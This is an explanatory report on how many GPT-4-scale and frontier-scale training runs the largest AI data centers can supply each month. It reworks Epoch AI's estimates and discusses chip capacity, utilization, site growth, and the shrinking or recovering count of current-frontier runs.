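# How many frontier-scale AI training runs one developer can do, and what that means for pace, concentration and regulation

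## What a training run is and why its size matters

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips process a very large body of data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) as they go. The size of a run is the total amount of arithmetic in it. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published by the research group Epoch AI in December 2025, Lee (2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs a month as large as the one behind GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's own run took 90 to 100 days, long enough for the Atlanta site to do about 70 runs of that size.

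New models are not arriving dozens of times faster than in 2023, although the growth in computing power would seem to allow it, so something else must set the time between one model and the next. Concentration is also a concern, because only a few companies can use sites with this much computing power, and they might get too far ahead for others to catch up. Some laws impose duties on developers of models above a certain training size, and some people want governments to limit how fast developers train stronger models. Both approaches depend on what counts as a "run" and how much computing it takes.

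### FLOP, chips and utilization

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. GPT-4's run probably took around 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros), according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. This figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a class in which the true value may be some 31 times higher or lower. It is therefore safer to use "GPT-4-scale" to mean 2e25 FLOP than to mean the amount GPT-4 actually used.

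A chip's speed is measured in a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second. The speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to write each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Over the past decade, developers have learned to train with fewer bits, going from 32 to 8 or even 4. For the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. These figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet puts the speed without sparsity at half, so ordinary ("dense") work on an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8.

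Data centers hold many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the Atlanta site had 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it rests on specifications, and real performance can differ. H100-equivalents also use 8-bit speeds, while Lee's figure of 23 runs a month assumes 16-bit training, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Redoing the calculation at 8 bits gives about twice as many runs from the same chips.

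No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Spreading a model over more chips tends to lower it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a communication overhead of 10% to 15% on 64 chips, plus 15% to 25% idle time when the model is split into four stages that run in sequence. Many runs fall below the typical range. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes a set of Turkish legal models, reports utilization of about 20% on at most 400 H100 chips.

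With a speed and a utilization, chips and days convert into FLOP by plain multiplication. Take 1,000 H100s that run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization:

1,000 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1e24 FLOP

A GPT-4-scale run is 20 times that, so it would occupy about 20,000 H100s for the month. At 20% utilization it would need 40,000.

Epoch AI prefers a second way of calculating the total when a developer has published enough detail. This method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and then by six. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. This method doesn't require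 a guess about utilization.

### From experiments to a released model

Frontier developers publish little about how they use their computing power. Reflection, a smaller company, described its own use at length in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published when it released Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download).

The long first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, which took 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips under four weeks at 21% utilization. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token, so only those count when calculating the compute used. Six times 23.4 billion active parameters times 23.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3e24 FLOP, a sixth of a GPT-4-scale run.

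Many smaller experimental runs came first. Reflection tested every proposed change to its data or methods on what it calls a ladder, a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and kept only the changes that helped reliably across these sizes. The final training run produces the model a developer releases, and published FLOP figures usually describe that run alone. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, based on evidence from GPT-4-era and earlier models.

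Post-training follows pretraining. (Reflection put a shorter "midtraining" stage between them, partly to let Beam handle up to a million tokens at once.) Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Beam made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on 10,500 chips, using more chip time than pretraining did.

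Post-training can take a large share of chip time without taking a large share of FLOP. In reinforcement learning the model writes its answers one token at a time, and chips often wait for a program to score the result. *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers' own report on a much smaller model, puts utilization in post-training well below 10% and the whole stage at less than 1% of the model's 5.7e22 FLOP. Reinforcement learning can also take more arithmetic per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to write an answer, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training step, for a total of ten operations per parameter per token instead of six. So a claim that post-training took "half the compute" can mean half the chip time or half the FLOP, and the two may differ greatly.

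The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that work on improving models increasingly concentrates on post-training, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*. Pretraining FLOP alone is therefore a less complete description of a new model than it was of GPT-4.

A new release can belong to the same generation as the model before it. For example, Reflection could put the pretrained Beam through another month of reinforcement learning and publish the result under a higher version number. A new generation starts from a new and larger pretraining run, and version numbers don't reliably distinguish the two. Similarly, when Epoch AI counts models above a given training size, it includes only those that involved a new training run.

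### Why larger runs have given more capable models

During pretraining, developers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. On text held back from training, the loss falls with computing along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Reflection writes it as

$L(C) = aC^b + c$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $a$ is a positive constant, $b$ is a negative number and $c$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The company fitted the curve to its small models and extended it. Beam landed where the curve predicted, and the recipe scaled predictably over a ten-thousandfold range of compute. A developer can therefore forecast roughly what loss a large run will reach before paying for it, which is a good part of why companies pay for them.

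The curve also flattens as compute grows. If $b$ were −0.1, halving the distance between the loss and its floor would take $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as much compute. Steady gains require runs that grow by multiples, and the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's estimated size.

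Models that predict text better also tend to be better at useful work, but this is an observed pattern that no theorem guarantees. Within one family of models, built with the same methods on similar data, scores on coding or science tests rise with compute predictably enough to forecast. The relation is looser across families, as Epoch AI notes, but it still exists.

Part of the looseness comes from algorithmic progress, because better methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Reflection's ladder shows how a company measures this internally. If a new data mixture, tested with 1e22 FLOP, reaches a loss that the old recipe would have needed 1.3e22 FLOP to reach, the change has a "compute efficiency" of 1.3. Reflection disregarded differences under 5%, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by that much by chance. Independent gains multiply,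 so a few modest ones can help as much as a much larger cluster.

A fixed number of FLOP therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of ability. A competent developer who used 2e25 FLOP today would get a much better model than GPT-4. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study that separates the effect of scale from that of shared and proprietary methods, concludes that algorithmic progress matters most below the frontier. It found that better techniques let much smaller models match what only far larger ones could do before, but that a company's private techniques did less to push the frontier itself. This fits the behavior of the leading developers, who keep buying chips as well as looking for better methods.

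### Sites, fleets and countries

Lee's estimate is for a single site, meaning one data center in one place. A developer's fleet is all the chips it can use across every site, and is usually a good deal larger. A training run can also span several sites, so the largest site doesn't set a firm limit on what a developer can train. Microsoft designed Fairwater Atlanta to work with its other data centers, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

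Using chips is also different from owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee that belongs to a direct competitor, SpaceXAI. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can't use a large part of them because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for its other products.

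Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4's training run cost 800 million dollars to buy, while the run itself cost about 40 million dollars in hardware depreciation and electricity. If a developer rents the hardware, the cloud company pays the larger sum up front and then also has a say in who gets the chips next.

Of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These national shares count chips by location, but the company using them may be based in another country. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of a site in the United Arab Emirates that the Emirati company G42 owns.

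## How the number of runs per month is calculated

The multiplication that converts chips and days into FLOP also gives the number of training runs a site could supply. It takes one more step, which is to divide by the size of a run:

runs per month = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds in a month ÷ FLOP per run

An average month has about 2.63 million seconds. If a site's capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the calculation uses the H100's peak speed at the run's precision. The terms are all multiplied or divided, so a 20% error in any one of them changes the result by roughly 20%, and several errors in the same direction compound.

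### Reworking the estimate of 23 runs

Lee took GPT-4's training compute and duration from Epoch AI's database of AI models, and the speed of the largest site at each date from its database of data centers. Lee forecast that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, Tennessee, would probably be able to do more than twice Fairwater Atlanta's 23 runs a month by the end of 2026. Lee also forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be able to do over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

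The Atlanta figure is easy to rework with 370,000 H100-equivalents, the H100's dense 16-bit speed and 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4:

370,000 × 9.9e14 FLOP per second ≈ 3.66e20 FLOP per second

3.66e20 FLOP per second × 2.63 million seconds ≈ 9.6e26 FLOP per month

9.6e26 FLOP per month ÷ 2.1e25 FLOP per run ≈ 46 runs per month

The chips could do 46 runs a month at full utilization. Lee's estimate of 23 is half that, which implies a utilization of about 50%, though Lee doesn't state one. Fifty percent is the top of the range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. The same chips could do 18 runs a month at 40% utilization, 14 at 30%, and about 10 at the 21% that Reflection reported for Beam's pretraining.

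Alternatively, Lee may have used a lower utilization and a higher capacity. A month before Lee's estimate, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the finished Wisconsin site at 5 million H100-equivalents. At that capacity, 225 runs a month would require a utilization of only 36%. If Lee used 36% for Atlanta as well, 23 runs a month would need about 510,000 H100-equivalents, far more than the 370,000 that Epoch AI later listed for the site. Lee wrote only that Colossus 2 would "more than double" the numbers, which also fits this reading better. Epoch AI expected that site to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is almost four times 370,000 but a little under three times 510,000.

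This is a guess about a calculation that Lee didn't publish in full, but it makes little practical difference. With Epoch AI's later capacity figures and moderate utilization, the Atlanta site could supply about 17 to 19 GPT-4-scale runs a month in late 2025, so 23 is a little high but roughly right.

### A rate of supply

Twenty-three runs a month is a rate, not the length of a run. A construction firm that completes 23 houses a month builds many at once, and each takes much longer than 32 hours (a month divided by 23).

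The monthly count is the same whether training runs happen side by side or one after another. A developer could split the Atlanta site into 70 equal parts of about 5,300 H100-equivalents and start a GPT-4-scale run on each. All 70 would finish after roughly three months, the time OpenAI's own run took, for an average of 23 a month. On paper, the developer could instead put the whole site on one run, finish it in about 32 hours and start the next. The formula gives the same count for both arrangements because it multiplies chips by seconds, so twice the chips for half the time gives the same total. In practice, there are limits on how far extra chips can shorten a run, so the count doesn't show that anyone could train a GPT-4 in a day or two.

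Epoch AI notes in its data on AI supercomputers that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took two weeks to train and would take under two hours on Colossus. The comparison is a fair illustration of how much faster the machines have become, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast. Training GPT-3 that quickly would require every chip in Colossus to work on that one model about as efficiently as a far smaller cluster did in 2020, and the division behind the two-hour figure doesn't show that they could.

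The GPT-4-scale run is a unit for expressing the total, and it doesn't indicate how the developer will use the capacity. A developer would not want 70 copies of GPT-4. Lee concludes that larger sites let laboratories increase both the size and the number of their experiments and final runs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training at the Fairwater sites as a range of workloads, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, rather than the single job it used to be. A private network between the sites lets Microsoft move this work to wherever chips are free.

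### The largest site now

Atlanta held the record for ten weeks. Epoch AI's list of record sites begins in August 2024 with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 took the lead that September and had reached 200,000 by February 2025. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, came next with 300,000, followed by Atlanta with 370,000 in October 2025. New Carlisle passed Atlanta on December 23, less than three weeks after Lee's estimate appeared. New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio then alternated in the lead until the following summer.

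In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take over in July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, from August, dates that step to the middle of June. Its estimate draws on SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, which lists the chips in each phase: 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, then 110,000 of the newer GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s. The site has grown since. Epoch AI still put it at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on November 27, 2026, but had raised the figure to 1,475,000 by November 30. The increase is about half of what Epoch AI had expected a third building to add in February 2027.

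The table applies the formula to the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, with Atlanta as it was in October 2025 for comparison. The capacities are Epoch AI's estimates. The counts assume 16-bit training and 2.1e25 FLOP per run.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Runs a month at 40% utilization | Runs a month at 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 73 | 91 |
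| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 51 | 63 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 41 | 51 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 38 | 48 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | 38 | 48 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | 370,000 | 18 | 23 |

So Lee's forecast for the end of 2026 has more than come true. Colossus 2 has four times the capacity that Epoch AI lists for Atlanta in October 2025. Atlanta's capacity has doubled since then, because two more buildings opened in June 2026.

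Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the record sites up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit uses ten data points, all of them estimates. When Epoch AI shifted the points at random within their likely errors and refitted the curve a thousand times, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The central estimate, extended to the end of November 2026, gives a little under 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the latest figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

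A doubling time of seven months is fast even for this industry. Since 2019, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power has grown more slowly than computing mostly because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

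Since the size of a GPT-4-scale run is fixed, the count grows as fast as capacity. At 40% utilization, the largest site could supply 4 such runs a month in August 2024 and can supply 73 now. Developers' largest runs have become much bigger over the same period, so the number of those a site can supply each month has not grown as much.

### The forecast of 225 runs a month

A site needs about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at 50% utilization, or 4.5 million at 40%, to supply 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* listed one working building with 446,000 H100-equivalents and a second due to bring the total to 889,000 in February 2027. No more capacity was due before the end of that year. On this schedule, Fairwater Wisconsin would end 2027 with enough capacity for 44 runs a month at 40% utilization, about a fifth of the 225 that Lee forecast.

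Lee's forecast still looks nearly right, but five months late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the whole site to be working by September 2027. Satellite images from May 2026 showed crews preparing the ground for a new layout with nine more buildings, which Epoch AI assumed would take the usual two years. That moves completion to May 2028, when the site would have 4,528,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, this comes to 224 runs a month, almost exactly Lee's number.

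Another company may reach that level first. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4,143,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's site in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, on January 1, 2028, one day after Lee's deadline. That would be enough for 205 runs a month at 40% utilization, or 257 at 50%. But Hyperion had no chips in operation when Epoch AI made the projection in September 2026, and the opening date comes from a Meta blog post.

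Projections for unfinished sites can change a lot in a few months. In its June list of record sites, Epoch AI projected that a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, which would have been nearly enough at 50% utilization. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for the site from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000, according to its change log, *AI data centers updates*. It now expects fewer of Nvidia's coming Rubin chips there and about 200,000 of the current B300s. The new total would supply 112 runs a month at 40% utilization. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* lists Meta as the owner and user of the chips, but marks this as speculative.

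### How far off the count could be

Few owners publish how many chips a site contains, so Epoch AI usually estimates the number from satellite images, following the steps in its *Methodology*. AI chips give off so much heat that much of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors or on the roof, where it is visible from above. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans, and use product specifications to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives the power available to the computing hardware. They divide that power by what one chip and its share of the server consume to get the number of chips, then multiply by the chip's speed to get the site's computing capacity.

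Other evidence serves as a check, such as air-quality permit applications for backup diesel generators, which often give the generators' size. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six independent indications of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For record-holding sites, which get more attention, it expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 and its opening dates to be within three months. With an error of up to a factor of 1.3 in either direction, Colossus 2's estimated 73 runs a month could be anywhere from 56 to 95.

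Occasionally an error is much larger. When Epoch AI first analyzed the Wisconsin building, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. It now estimates 369 megawatts. Amazon's standard data centers are also hard to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no cooling fans in view. Epoch AI could also have missed a large site, most likely outside the United States. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, although it looks for the largest sites first.

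Even an exact power figure doesn't show which chips a site contains. When no one has disclosed the type, Epoch AI assumes that the site contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. A wrong assumption can change the estimate of computing capacity more than a wrong power figure can. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, because it had assumed that the site ran on one model of Huawei chip and now lists several kinds. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. This risk is smaller for Colossus 2, because most of the chip counts come from the company's own filing.

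Atlanta's figures have been steadier. Epoch AI has listed the two buildings open in October 2025 at 370,000 H100-equivalents, then at 374,000 and most recently, in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, at 388,000. The difference amounts to about one run a month.

Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit speeds doubles the count. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. A developer who used 2.1e25 FLOP today would probably do the same, and at 40% utilization Colossus 2 could then supply 146 runs a month instead of 73. The 16-bit count is better for comparisons with 2023, but the 8-bit count is closer to what a developer could do now. If two published counts use different precisions, half of the apparent growth between them may come from that difference.

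Utilization is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish it for their largest runs. If utilization is in the typical range of 30% to 50% and the capacity estimate could be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, the 16-bit count for Colossus 2 could be between 42 and 119.

Even 42 runs a month would be possible only if every chip spent the entire month in a training run. Utilization doesn't account for the hours when chips are broken, under maintenance or waiting for the next job. The sites in Epoch AI's database typically draw 60% to 80% of the power they could, which Epoch AI attributes to idle time and maintenance. Power draw is only a rough guide to how much arithmetic the chips are doing, but it suggests that a realistic monthly count is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

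Finally, the formula treats each site as a single machine used by one developer. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a site may not be devoted to a single training run and that several users may share it. The likely users of Fairwater Atlanta are OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft says the Fairwater network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI research team and its Copilot assistant, among others, and Copilot's share is used to answer users rather than to train models.

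Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. Epoch AI doesn't say how they divide the site, and such arrangements are often secret. If they divided it equally, each could do about 24 GPT-4-scale runs a month at 40% utilization. Lee calculated roughly the same number for the whole of Atlanta a year earlier.

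## Why the count depends on the size of run chosen

Colossus 2 can supply 73 runs a month only if each run is as large as GPT-4's, and developers have trained much larger models since 2023. In summer 2026, when the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it could supply about 54 GPT-4-scale runs a month at 40% utilization. A common guess is that the largest models of early 2026 each took 1.3e27 FLOP to train, 62 times as much as GPT-4. The same site could supply only 0.9 runs of that size a month at 16-bit precision, or 1.8 at 8-bit.

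People use "frontier-scale" for either size. Some also use it for the smallest run that can now match an older model's abilities, which keeps shrinking as methods improve. The number of "frontier-scale runs" a developer can do with the same chips can therefore rise quickly, stay flat or fall, depending on which size is meant.

### Growth in sites and growth in runs

The number of possible GPT-4-scale runs grows as fast as computing capacity, which increases 3.3-fold a year at the largest site. The number of possible runs at the current frontier also depends on how fast the largest runs grow, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put at fivefold a year in November 2026. If both trends continue, the number of frontier runs the largest site can do falls by about a third each year (3.3 / 5 = 0.66).

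Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six times a year for growth in run size, and most of its simulations of growth in the largest site fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. At the extremes of these ranges, the count could fall by 62% a year or rise by 28%. The two trends also cover different periods, because the record of sites starts only in August 2024.

Runs have grown faster than sites partly because they last longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.4 gives 4.6, close to the fivefold growth in run size. A longer run occupies its chips for more of the year, so fewer such runs fit. Epoch AI also sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a length it expects frontier runs to reach around 2027. After that, runs could grow faster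 than the largest site only if developers gave each run a larger share of the site or spread it over several sites.

A single training run may soon use most of a record-size data center. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend held. Its projections for Meta's Hyperion data center at the start of 2028 range from 3.7 million to 4.1 million, so such a run would take up about 60% to 68% of that site.

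### How large the largest runs are

Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, so the count of current-frontier runs relies on outside estimates. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest known runs, lists Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 at 4e26, Grok 3 at 3e26 and GPT-5 at 6e25.

The Grok 4 figure is plausible given the hardware. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, five months before xAI released the model. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the whole site would have needed about ten weeks to do 5e26 FLOP. But estimates of xAI's largest run vary widely. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 Transformer article, mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed a 1e27 FLOP run, as well as estimates closer to 1e26.

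If GPT-4.5 was trained on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization, the run would have used about 3e26 FLOP at 16-bit precision or 6e26 at 8-bit. Epoch AI's figure of 4e26 lies between the two.

Estimates of training compute for early 2026 come mostly from writers on AI forums, who infer it from the chips a company probably had. Two such estimates for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, use no information about the run itself. One assumes that Anthropic could spare 300 megawatts in late 2025, enough to power 200,000 H100s. That many H100s running for three months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization would perform 1.3e27 FLOP. The other assumes that a third of about 500,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips were used for three months at 30% utilization, which gives 5e26 FLOP.

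Estimates of this kind make the count of current-frontier runs partly circular. If a run uses 200,000 H100s for three months, Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, has room for about seven runs at once, which works out to 2.5 a month. This result depends almost entirely on the guess about how many chips a developer would commit to one model.

The evidence for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is slightly better. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Neither said how long the run lasted or how many FLOP it used. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning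 and alignment, but doesn't give the run's size.

Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Grace Blackwell chip, so 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, they would do roughly 5e26 FLOP a month, or 1.6e27 in three months. Two months at 30% utilization would give 8e26, and four months at 50% would give 2.6e27. Training at 16 bits would halve these totals, and they could also be lower if reinforcement learning took up much of the time.

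The table compares the two counts at four dates, using the largest site and the largest run known or estimated at the time. It assumes 40% utilization and 16-bit precision throughout. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is a Google model from December 2023.

| Date | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Largest run so far (FLOP) | GPT-4-scale runs a month | Runs of the largest size a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80,000 | 5e25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 4 | 1.7 |
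| February 2025 | 200,000 | 4e26 (GPT-4.5) | 10 | 0.5 |
| July 2025 | 300,000 | 5e26 (Grok 4) | 15 | 0.6 |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1.6e27 (GPT-6 Astra, rough estimate) | 73 | 1.0 |

The GPT-4-scale count rose 18-fold in 27 months. The current-frontier count fell steeply in the first six months and then partly recovered, because the largest runs grew only about threefold between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra while the largest site grew almost fivefold. If GPT-6 Astra was trained in 8-bit, as its estimate assumes, the fairer figure for November 2026 is 1.9 a month, slightly above where the current-frontier count started. Across these four dates, the current-frontier count stayed near one a month rather than falling steadily by a third a year. That is what we would expect if developers plan their largest runs around the largest machines they can get.

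### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

A model's name used to indicate roughly how large its training run was. OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On that pattern GPT-5 would have used about 2e27 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that it used 6e25, three times GPT-4's compute and less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* dates the end of this pattern to GPT-4 and treats GPT-4.5 as the only later model whose name matched its pretraining compute.

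Many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Some commentators concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests this idea with Meta's Llama 3, a family of eight models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, released within eight months of each other. The essay uses the relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores in that family to predict how GPT-4.5 would score, given its figure of ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

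So the larger run had worked about as well as anyone should have expected, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that they could make much more post-training worthwhile by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training is no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

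OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because post-training needs a lot of specially made data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Competitors were also gaining on OpenAI, particularly in coding. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

OpenAI was short of chips as well. By You's estimate, it had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have tied up around half of its GPUs for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve users and run experiments.

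Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures rely on press reports of the company's projections. A count of possible runs based on the size of OpenAI's newest model would have risen sixfold when GPT-5 came out, even if OpenAI had added no chips.

The episode also shows that the largest model isn't necessarily the best one. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly beat its rivals. A count based on the largest run at the time can therefore be based on a model that few people would choose to copy.

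Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary. When post-training is only 1% of a developer's training compute, tripling it adds just 2% to the total. But by one estimate post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would match pretraining in about eight months. Scaling it further would then take as much extra compute as scaling up pretraining. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

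That prediction almost certainly came true. At 40% utilization, GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips would have passed GPT-4.5's estimated total in under four weeks at 8-bit precision, or about seven weeks at 16-bit. You also expected no new pretraining run to reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027. The estimates for Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra suggest that at least one developer did so in 2026, but no developer has confirmed it.

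The names still don't follow the old pattern, in which each whole version number meant about 100 times more training compute. Two such steps from GPT-4 would put GPT-6 at about 2e29 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, at 1.6e27 FLOP, used about 75 times as much compute as GPT-4, or roughly what the name "GPT-5" once implied. A hundredfold step every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You considers unrealistic. A step every three years would require about fivefold growth a year.

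### Smaller runs for the same ability

GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and outperformed it at many useful tasks, including coding and search, with less than a sixth of the training compute. Such savings raise the number of runs reaching a given level of ability that a site could do, even if the site doesn't grow. If the compute needed falls to a third each year while the largest site grows 3.3-fold, that number rises about tenfold a year.

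Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about 3× and 4× a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and it includes gains from post-training, which older work mostly left out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

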